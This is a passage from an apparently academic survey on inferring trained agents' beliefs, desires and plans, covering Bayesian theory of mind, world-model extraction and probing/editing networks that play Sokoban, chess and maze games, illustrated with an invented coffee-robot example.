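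How an agent prioritises its desires remains an open problem. In 2024, Gimenez-Abalos listed as future work questions such as why an agent delivered soup before putting another onion in the pot. Montese is now working on these questions and plans to use potential intentions to identify which desires an agent is actively pursuing, then map whether pursuing one desire helps, hinders or does not affect another.

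Winikoff's contrastive explanations are for BDI agents, but potential intentions might help to produce similar ones from a policy graph. To explain why the robot went to the kitchen instead of the shop, Winikoff's mechanism requires information about whether the shop was available to the robot. Intention values alone don't provide this, because a low value for shop coffee could mean that the robot didn't want it or couldn't get it. Suppose the potential intention for shop coffee is 0.95 and the actual intention is 0.05, while the values for kitchen coffee are 0.78 and 0.70 (invented numbers again). Both options were available and the robot pursued the kitchen, which supports the valuing "shop < kitchen". If the potential intention for the shop had been zero, the choice would not have been evidence of a preference.

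A potential intention calculated from a policy graph can only reflect actions the robot has taken. If the robot dislikes shop coffee so much that it never goes to the shop, the graph has no path there, so the potential intention is zero. An investigator could then mistake the robot's strongest preferences for a lack of opportunity. To avoid this, the investigator could make the robot try the missing actions in a simulator and add the results to the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest similar deliberate exploration to fill gaps in the data.

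Even with a complete graph, the potential intention reflects how likely the robot is to succeed, which may differ from what the robot expects. So a robot that wrongly believes the coffee machine won't work looks the same as one that dislikes the coffee.

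## Inferring what the agent believes, including what it gets wrong

In the log of 200 coffee runs, the robot went to the shop four times while Ann was in her office. Those trips could show that it slightly likes the shop. But if Ann was behind her monitor and the camera missed her, the robot went because it believed she was out, and the manager should check the camera.

A policy graph can't separate these readings, because it contains what the observer knew, and the robot may have been wrong about it.

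*Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* gives an example of the explanation people would want. An agent moved up because it wanted a sponge and believed that sponges were there, and it believed this because it saw one in the upper part of its visual input. The explanation still works if the object was actually a yellow brick, because it describes the world as the agent took it to be. An observer who used only the facts couldn't explain why an agent that wanted a sponge went to fetch a brick.

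### Working back through perception and planning

The usual way to infer what an agent believes is to model how an agent with given beliefs and desires would act, then use Bayes' rule to work back from its actions to its beliefs and desires. Psychologists call this *Bayesian theory of mind* ("theory of mind" is the ability to attribute mental states to others). *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presented a framework for attributing beliefs and desires jointly. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added what the agent perceives and tested the resulting model against human judgements.

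In the main example, a hungry student is on a campus with three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two spots where they can park. From the office door, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. An observer who considered only the objects the student approached could not reach this conclusion, because no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

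The model has three steps. The agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs, and plans a route to what it wants. For a single action, Bayes' rule gives:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the action, S is the situation, P is what the agent perceives in it, D is the agent's desires, and B₀ and B₁ are its beliefs before and after looking. The factors on the right are, in order, the planning step, the belief update, the perception step, and the observer's prior probability for each combination.

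The model makes a strong rationality assumption. It assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and chooses among actions by the exponential formula used in inverse reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for every step it walks. The agent's false beliefs can therefore come from a bad initial guess or from something it couldn't see, but not from bad reasoning.

### When the robot sees Ann

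Suppose Ann is in her office and the robot sets off for the shop. An observer considers two explanations, which start out equally likely. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Thinks Ann is out, likes office coffee best | Thinks Ann is in, prefers the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of walking towards the shop | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the walk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
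| Chance of turning back on seeing Ann | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability after turning back | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The walk doesn't help the observer choose between the two explanations, because both predict it equally well. Then the robot passes Ann's open door, sees her and turns back. The probability of the first explanation becomes (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The observer can now infer that the robot was heading for the shop because it wrongly thought Ann was out.

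There are two other combinations of belief and desire. The robot might think Ann is out and prefer the shop anyway, or it might think she is in, like office coffee best, and have set off for the shop by a fluke. Suppose the fluke has a probability of 0.1, and preferences alone determine how the robot reacts to Ann, as in the table. If all four combinations start with a probability of 0.25, turning back raises the probability of the first explanation to 0.75 and leaves the others at about 0.08 each.

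If the robot walks on instead, the observer can be about 94 per cent sure that it prefers the shop. But the probability that it had thought Ann was out is 0.52, almost unchanged. A robot that prefers the shop goes there whatever it believes about Ann, so its behaviour is hardly any evidence of that belief.

The perception step also affects how much the robot's behavior changes the probabilities of the two explanations in the table. If the robot has only an even chance of noticing Ann as it passes, and turns back with probability 0.1 under either explanation when it doesn't notice her, then turning back raises the probability of the first explanation to 0.83 instead of 0.9. Walking on lowers it to 0.36 instead of 0.1, because the robot may still not know that Ann is in.

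For longer sequences, the observer can keep a running weight for each hypothesis and multiply it by the probability of each new action under that hypothesis. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses this procedure to infer an agent's goal along with facts the observer can't see. But it assumes the agent has perfect knowledge of its environment, so it attributes only true beliefs and could not explain the robot's walk to the shop as a mistake.

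A trained robot might also turn back without holding any belief about Ann beforehand. Some networks have no memory and act only on the current camera image. Such a robot could have learned to head for the shop when no person is in view and for the office when Ann is in view. One can test for this by letting the robot see Ann's office empty on some mornings and occupied on others, then placing it in the same spot in the corridor with the door closed. If it behaves the same way every morning, there is no sign that it carries a belief about Ann from one place to the next.

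### Agreement with human judgements

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a triangle moving among food trucks. After each animation, participants rated how much the triangle liked each truck and what it had expected to find in the far spot. The researchers compared the average ratings for 73 scenarios with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

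| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing the penalty for walking from the model worsens its belief predictions almost as much as preventing it from attributing false beliefs does, because a detour is evidence of what someone hoped to find only if they would rather walk less.

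The model based on movement cues predicted people's judgments of the agent's beliefs about as well as the full model did, but its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed finer differences. A second experiment separated the models more clearly. In it, 176 people saw only the agent's path and had to work out where three hidden food carts stood. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with their answers, compared with 0.61 for the movement-cue model.

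These figures show that the model attributes beliefs much as people do. They can't show that the attributions are correct, since the triangles had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues also left out five of the 78 scenarios they generated because no rational agent would have moved that way. An investigator can't leave out a learned policy's irrational behaviour, which may be the part that most needs explaining. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may attribute rationality in situations where it is absent. In those situations, a method that matches human intuition would produce wrong explanations that people readily accept.

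### Mistakes about what actions do

The student was wrong about where a truck was, but an agent can also be wrong about what its own actions do. Suppose the coffee robot trained on carpet and someone has since polished the kitchen floor. The robot brakes as it did on carpet, slides past the machine, reverses and slides past again. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the agent knows how slippery the floor is, so it might infer that the robot wants to be on the far side of the machine.

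Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume instead that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it. Their method starts with tasks whose rewards the investigator knows and looks for the imagined world that best accounts for the person's actions. It can't learn this world from recorded outcomes, because the person may have expected something else to happen. It therefore works through the value of each action:

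Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) over the outcomes s′ that the person expects

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The first line turns expectations into values, and the exponential formula turns values into action probabilities. The algorithm adjusts the expectations to maximize the probability of the recorded actions.

Many imagined worlds can fit the same actions, just as many rewards can. If the investigator has only watched the robot fetch coffee, its actions fit a world in which every movement leads straight to the coffee machine. Reddy and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to observe several tasks, because a robot that turns left for coffee and right for the letter tray presumably doesn't think both turns lead to the same place. The other is to assume that the robot expects only outcomes that some action could really produce from its position.

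In one experiment, an artificial user moved around a simulated grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls, so that "left" might mean "down", and an algorithm was used to infer which controls the user thought it had. Accuracy improved with the number of tasks, and the problem was harder when the scrambling varied from place to place. Another artificial user steered a moving point as if inertia didn't exist, so it kept overshooting the target or leaving the screen. The algorithm correctly inferred that this user expected the keys to set the point's speed, when they set its acceleration.

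Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. They crashed often, and the physics that best explained their play was slower than the game's real physics. Reddy and colleagues used this result to build an assistant that estimated where a player expected each key press to take the craft and fired whichever thruster would take it there. Players crashed significantly less often with this help, and their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

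This is encouraging but indirect evidence about what the players believed. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped any beginner. Reddy and colleagues also note that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much thought.

Applying the method to a trained policy is also difficult because the investigator must know what the policy wants. The developer knows the training reward, but the policy may pursue something else, as the CoinRun character did. An investigator who assumed that the character wanted the coin would have to explain why it ran past by attributing a false belief to it, such as that coins only count beside the right-hand wall. This belief could fit the behaviour quite well, and the method would provide no grounds for rejecting it.

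Reddy and colleagues found that learning how a user imagines the world works was usually too difficult without known rewards. They preferred to learn this first from tasks with known rewards, then use it to infer the rewards in new tasks. In the grid world, this approach recovered accurate rewards from a user with mistaken beliefs. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than their approach.

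### Inferring both at once

Joint inference is easier if the investigator can describe the possible beliefs and desires with a few numbers. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) developed such a method for neuroscience in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They call an animal "rational but not optimal" if it makes the best choices according to its own flawed model of the world. They try to recover both that model and the animal's rewards.

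Their test task is a virtual-reality game in which a firefly appears briefly on the ground. The player has to steer to where the firefly was and stop close enough to earn a reward. There are no landmarks, so the player must estimate its own position from the apparent motion of the ground, and its uncertainty grows along the way. An experimenter can see the player's true position but not the player's estimate of it.

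Kwon and colleagues first train a single neural network to play the game under a range of assumptions, including how the controls work, how noisy the player's senses are and what counts as success. The network receives these assumptions as extra inputs, so it can represent many different players, each rational given its own assumptions. To explain a particular player, the algorithm generates many versions of what that player might have perceived and adjusts the assumptions to make the recorded path as probable as possible.

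The same reasoning applies to a coffee robot that stops short of the machine when the lights are out. It may falsely believe its wheels have carried it further than they have, or it may be content to stop half a metre away, which is closer to a preference. In an invented example, a robot whose wheels cover only 90 per cent of the distance it thinks they do will stop one metre short on a ten-metre trip and half a metre short on a five-metre trip. A robot that is content with half a metre will stop that far away both times. Trips of different lengths can therefore distinguish the belief from the preference, but only because the investigator is considering just these two explanations.

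Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated players whose assumptions they knew, and the estimates closely matched the true values. But those players were rational in the required sense. The algorithm returns the best-fitting setting of the assumptions even when none fits a network's behaviour well, so an investigator should also check the quality of the fit.

### Extracting a world model from choices

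*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reverses the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer an agent's goal when the world is known. It takes the goals as known and recovers the agent's *world model*, an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another.

They prove that the policy of any sufficiently capable agent contains such a model, however the agent was built or trained. The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent can see the current state fully. The agent must also accept goals as instructions, including goals made up of several steps, and choose its actions without randomness. If its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for goals of up to n steps, one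 can recover each probability with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof includes a procedure for recovering the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressing the button on the kitchen machine fills the cup seven times in ten. The investigator gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- turn left now, then press the button on ten separate occasions and get at most k full cups;
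- turn right now, then press the button on ten separate occasions and get more than k full cups.

A capable robot chooses the likelier option, and its first turn reveals which one it chose, so the investigator never needs to let it press the button. When k is 6, the chance of at most k full cups is 0.35, so the robot turns right. When k is 7, the chance is 0.62, so it turns left. The investigator gets the estimate by subtracting 0.5 from the value of k at which the robot switches and dividing by the number of presses, which gives (7 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. With 100 presses, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

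The robot doesn't need to be very good at this. One hundred presses count as a goal of 201 steps, and for a goal of that length the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.05 when δ = 0.1. When δ = 0.9, the robot may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but the error is still at most about 0.14. The guarantee is least useful for rare events. If the machine floods the kitchen once in 10,000 presses, even a very capable robot may never have learned that this is possible.

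So far the procedure recovers a model of the real world, which the investigator may already have. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that recovers the agent's own picture of the world. It assumes that the agent has a world model and makes nearly the best choices according to it. The investigator asks the same questions, but the answers now show what the agent expects to happen.

This variant could separate the two robots that avoided kitchen coffee, one because it doubted the machine and the other because it disliked the coffee. Given the ten-press goal, the robot that expects the machine to work three times in ten switches at k = 3, and the robot that expects it to work every time switches at k = 10. The taste of the coffee doesn't affect either value of k, because the goal is only about full cups.

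Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and measured the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

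The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. Increasing goal depth beyond about 50 hardly reduced the error, while more training continued to reduce it. The remaining error is probably mostly in the agent's own model of the world. After 500 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state only about five times, so its model is bound to be rough, and the procedure recovers that rough model.

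However, these agents planned with an explicit world model learned from the random steps. The procedure had no access to that model, but the experiment doesn't show how well extraction works on a network trained without one. The theorem covers such networks if they are capable enough, but few robots could interpret a goal such as getting at most seven full cups out of ten.

The result also doesn't extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at goals it must achieve with its next action, its policy doesn't narrow down the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. If every action were equally likely to fill the cup, any choice would be optimal, whether that likelihood was 0.1 or 0.9.

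The theorem also doesn't imply that a narrow agent has a world model, because such an agent can't answer questions about goals other than its own. A robot that only fetches coffee might need just a few habits. But the proof needs fewer goals than "general" suggests, since a small set of either-or goals is enough to recover each probability.

Even for a general agent, Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model may also leave out causes. For example, it could record that Ann's light and Ann's presence change together without recording which causes the other. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see everything, so it covers expectations about what actions do, not beliefs about who is behind a closed door. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026),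 studies agents that can't see everything.

### Hypotheses from a language model

In most of these methods, a person has to decide which beliefs and desires to consider. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do this instead. Given a description of events and a question such as "Did the robot think Ann was out?", the model picks out the relevant facts, proposes a few possible values for each mental state and discards the implausible ones. It also estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule, such as how likely a robot with a certain belief and goal is to turn back.

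The program chooses the structure of the explanation too. It starts with the latest moment and a small set of mental states, and scores each candidate model by

U = −H − α × (number of mental states)

where H is the uncertainty of the answer, measured as entropy, and α is a penalty for complexity. It adds a mental state if this raises the score. If the score is still too low, it includes an earlier moment. In the Ann example, the uncertainty is 1 bit after the walk, when the two explanations are equally likely, and 0.47 bits after the robot turns back.

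Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks for inferring what characters believe, want or will do next. The method can also handle beliefs about other people's beliefs. In earlier combinations of language models and Bayesian inference, a person had to specify the relevant mental states for each kind of problem.

The scoring rule favours explanations that leave less uncertainty, even if they are less accurate. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot began to want a recharge on its way to the shop, which would make it turn back with probability 0.9 whatever it thought about Ann. Including this possibility lowers the probability that it had thought Ann was out from 0.90 to 0.78, and raises the uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.77 bits. The rule would therefore leave out the desire to recharge, even if the robot's battery often runs low.

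The estimated probabilities are a second weakness when the subject is a trained robot, because a language model was trained on a lot of text about how people behave when they discover a mistake, but probably none about this particular policy. An investigator with a simulator could measure the probability directly by letting the robot look into Ann's empty office, placing her there once it has left for the shop, and counting how often it turns back when it sees her.

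## Reading beliefs, goals and plans inside the network

An investigator with a copy of the robot's network can test more directly whether the robot thought Ann was out when it set off for the shop.

### Probes and edits

The investigator first trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a concept such as "Ann is out" from the network's activations, much as Sreedharan and colleagues did for their users' concepts. Most probes multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the probe computes the score 3h₁ − h₂, where a score above 3 means that Ann is out. Activations of 1 and 2 give a score of 1, so the probe predicts that Ann is in.

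An accurate probe doesn't show that the policy uses the concept, or even that the network has computed it. The camera image shows Ann, so a classifier could find her even in a network that merely passes the image along. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and measure how much more accurate the probe on the trained network is.

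A probe may also detect something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. If Ann's light is always off when she is out, a probe for her absence will succeed on a network that encodes only the light. Researchers can address this by collecting examples in which one occurs without the other. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does this for robots that follow written instructions. It keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction, for example from picking up the ketchup to picking up the milk, so a probe that relies only on the scene can't identify the right target.

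Even if the information is there, the policy may ignore it. The final step is therefore to edit the activations. The smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α is

h′ = h + p × (α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

where h is the list of activations and p the list of probe weights. To raise the score from 1 to 6 in the example, the investigator changes the activations from (1, 2) to (1, 2) + (3, −1) × 5/10 = (2.5, 1.5). If the robot was about to enter Ann's office and now sets off for the shop, the network probably uses this state as a belief about Ann. If nothing changes, either the network ignores the information or the probe has found the wrong pattern. If the robot spins on the spot, the edit has probably just disrupted the network. Random edits of the same size show how much any disturbance would change the behaviour.

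### Planned routes in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a network that plays Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in planner or a model of the game. Its memory carries over from one move to the next and holds 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of three layers.

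The researchers chose two concepts for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square but did far better than a probe given the raw board. Across all the squares, the probes' answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded routes moved closer to what the player later did.

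To test whether the network follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short one. They edited its memory to mark the squares on the short route "never" and to mark the first step of the long route. Depending on the layer, the player then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of the walking levels, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random edits. In the box levels, the edits worked 56 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits.

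*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar network on much harder levels and found that a probe can predict well while edits based on it have very little effect. In the table, the F1 score measures how well the probe predicts, where 100 is perfect. The next column gives the percentage of edits after which the player acted as the edit implied. The last column is more lenient and counts a success if the researchers could get any alternative move that didn't obviously ruin the level.

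| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked | Lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next target is the closest of these to a goal, and edits to it had the least effect. The box directions clearly influence the player, but when the researchers stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed that instead. Language models show a similar gap between storing a plan and using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found a site that both held a plan and influenced the output in only one of the models it tested, and *Represented but Not Used* (2026) cites evidence that features that are easy to decode need not be the main influences on a model's text.

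Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan without probes in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square. They inspected all of them and found 59 that together contain the plan. For example, a high number in a "down" channel means a box on that square will go down. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

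Direct edits to the player's channels changed its move 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits using the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had given weight to channels that only happened to vary with the plan. They add that the player's channels affect its moves only when the player isn't pushing a box. This may be why Bush and colleagues had so much success in levels where the player only had to walk.

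The connections between channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers that travel back along a route and erase it. So the researchers recovered an intended route, beliefs about where things are, and some beliefs about what each push does.

The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, and training deducts 0.1 points for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues didn't find a matching preference for short routes in its channels, which don't represent a route's length. A short route usually connects a box to a target first, and its activations then suppress those of rival routes. The researchers used this knowledge to make the player take the longer route. "It chose this route because it was shorter" therefore describes the network's habits well, even though the network didn't represent length when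 choosing.

Reading the plan can also explain behaviour that looks pointless. The player often walks in circles, especially at the start of a level. According to the 2024 study, the decoded plan changes 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that circling gives the network time to work out a plan before it makes a push it can't undo. A policy graph would probably class the circling as unintentional, because it brings no box closer to a target.

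### Look-ahead in chess

The Sokoban work had a precedent in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves, but the researchers used the network alone. Given a position, the network immediately outputs a probability for each move. It might do this purely by recognising familiar patterns, without considering future moves.

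They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, and made a slightly altered copy of each position. They then ran the network on the original while replacing its activations for one square with those from the altered copy, a technique called *activation patching*. If this makes the correct move much less likely, those activations held information the network needed.

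The most revealing square was the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important other square in each puzzle averaged a reduction of only 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

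Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the probe's accuracy was low at that depth. The network also considers alternatives. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares needed for one line often made it choose the other. But the mechanisms varied a lot with the type of position, so an explainer can't assume that a finding from one position applies to another.

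These studies recovered a planned line of play and some of the alternatives to it. Treating such a plan as an intention can be a mistake, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. For each layer, they worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but ended up playing a different one.

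Look-ahead was still working in the puzzles the network failed to solve. Probes predicted the player's second move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in the puzzles it solved, and patching the relevant squares still had a large effect. Most of the winning lines included a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead of the winning one. Yet in 97 per cent of cases, it rated the player's position as better after the winning move than after the move it played.

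Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safety. When they edited the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit corrected 519 wrong answers and made 129 right answers wrong. Edits based on other chess concepts also helped, though less, so "a preference for safety" is probably a fair but approximate label for what overrides the plan.

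An explainer who read only the middle layers would say that the network intended to play the winning move, but it played a quiet move instead. Someone who saw only that move might conclude that the network had missed the win. To count as an intention, a decoded plan must prevail over whatever competes with it, not merely affect the output.

### Moving the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

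In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, a formula based on three distances correctly predicted the network's choice 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it.

The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network had high activations at the location of the cheese. When they set a single activation in one of these channels to a large positive value, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They also replaced the activations in all 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared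 with 11 per cent if it was in the same place.

Editing these channels gave the researchers only partial control over where the network went. They measured how likely it was to head straight for a chosen square, averaged over the steps of the path and over all squares. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

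The results fit a belief about where the cheese is at least as well as they fit a goal, which is what Mini and colleagues say these channels represent. If the activations come from a maze where the cheese is far from the top right, the network tends to ignore that location, just as it ignores real cheese there. Subtracting the pattern that the cheese produces often has the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. Adding more of the pattern doesn't make the network more likely to go for the cheese, though one might expect it to if the pattern represented how much the network wanted the cheese.

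For the coffee robot, the equivalent would be an edit that makes it look for the coffee machine in the meeting room. That would show that the robot has an editable belief about the machine's location and that something draws it there, but not what that something is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, make good use of decoded beliefs of this kind by judging an agent's moves against its internal map as well as the real one.

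Some researchers doubt that there is a goal to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then training a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier failed, and the paper concludes that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal. This is a good reason not to expect a universal goal detector. But the tasks only involved sorting points into groups, and the classifier had to find a pattern shared by separately trained networks, so it could fail even if each network represented its goal in its own way.

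Another approach is to predict an agent's goals from its training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and reports a good fit. This approach may well be more practical for a developer who wants to know what a robot will pursue, but it doesn't identify which internal state causes the robot's behavior on a particular trip.

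### Can a network have separate beliefs?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) had already argued, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, that such states may not exist. They begin with the ordinary assumption that beliefs and desires have content, cause behaviour, and are separate enough for a person to gain or lose one at a time. They call this combination *propositional modularity*.

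Two of its examples illustrate the separateness. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice has two reasons to go to her office, to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could have led her to go, and people assume there is a fact about which one did. Perhaps she went that day only because she wanted to talk to her assistant.

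Ramsey and colleagues argue that some neural networks spread everything they have learned over the same connections, all of which contribute to every output, so it makes no sense to ask which piece of information caused a particular output. They conclude that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They take no position on whether human memory does work this way.

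If the coffee robot's network were of this kind, the explanation "it went to the shop because it believed Ann was out" could not be true in the realist's sense, however well it predicted the robot's trips. It could still meet Dennett's weaker standard.

The Sokoban network has separate states of the relevant kind. When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, one channel stores the second push well in advance. The channel that drives immediate moves becomes active for that push only after the first box has passed. The network therefore contains a plan that has no effect at first but takes effect later, and this difference resembles the distinction between Alice's two desires. Researchers can also alter one route in the network, and the player then follows another.

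The maze network is a less clear case because its 11 channels also carry information other than the cheese's location that affects behaviour. If they held only the location, replacing their values with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place would have changed nothing, but it changed the most likely move 11 per cent of the time.

These experiments don't fully answer the 1990 argument, which is mainly about lasting memories such as Henry's. A network stores its lasting knowledge in its weights, but most of the edits changed activations that represent the current board. The nearest evidence about weights comes from Taufeeque and colleagues' work on Sokoban. They multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, and the network, trained on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level. When they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" routes suppress each other,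 both routes stayed active. So some of the network's know-how is separable, but knowing how to push boxes differs from believing that the keys are in the refrigerator.

The networks were also unusually easy to search because, in all three games, they store information about each part of the board in a corresponding part of the network. A robot's network that combines camera images with wheel positions may not be organised this way. The experiments show that training can produce separate states that cause behaviour, but an investigator has to test whether a particular robot has them.

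### When a goal falls short of a desire

Even if the investigator finds a separate state that draws the robot towards coffee, one could still object that it isn't a desire. A desire for coffee should help to explain why the robot goes to the kitchen, borrows a card and waits for Ann, depending on what it believes. It should also persist when the coffee machine is out of view. Mini and colleagues found something much narrower, a response to cheese in the maze that has less influence, and often none, when the cheese is far away.

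Dependence on context doesn't by itself rule out a desire, since people also want cake more when it is in front of them. The maze network also has some of the flexibility one would expect of a desire, because the same edit leads to different moves in different mazes as the network finds its way around the walls. A more serious problem is that the edits don't separate wanting the cheese from registering where it is.

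An investigator could test for this separation in the coffee robot by editing only the suspected desire and leaving unchanged every state that registers where the machines are and whether they work. If the edited state stands for wanting coffee, weakening it should make trips to the kitchen, the shop and Ann's office all rarer. If only the kitchen trips become rarer, the state is more likely to concern the kitchen.

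Without a result like that, a belief-desire model should include the conditions on the goal. For the maze network, this would be "it goes to the cheese if the cheese is close, and otherwise usually towards the top right". "It wants cheese" is simpler, but it would lead a listener to expect the network to cross the maze to reach it.

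## Language-model agents: stated reasons, preferences and internal states

Suppose the coffee robot gets a new controller built on a *language model*, a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next word. A program describes the situation ("You are in the corridor and Ann's door is closed"), and the model continues the text with a command such as "go to the kitchen". The program then carries out the command and adds the result to the text. Together, the model and the program make up a *language-model agent*.

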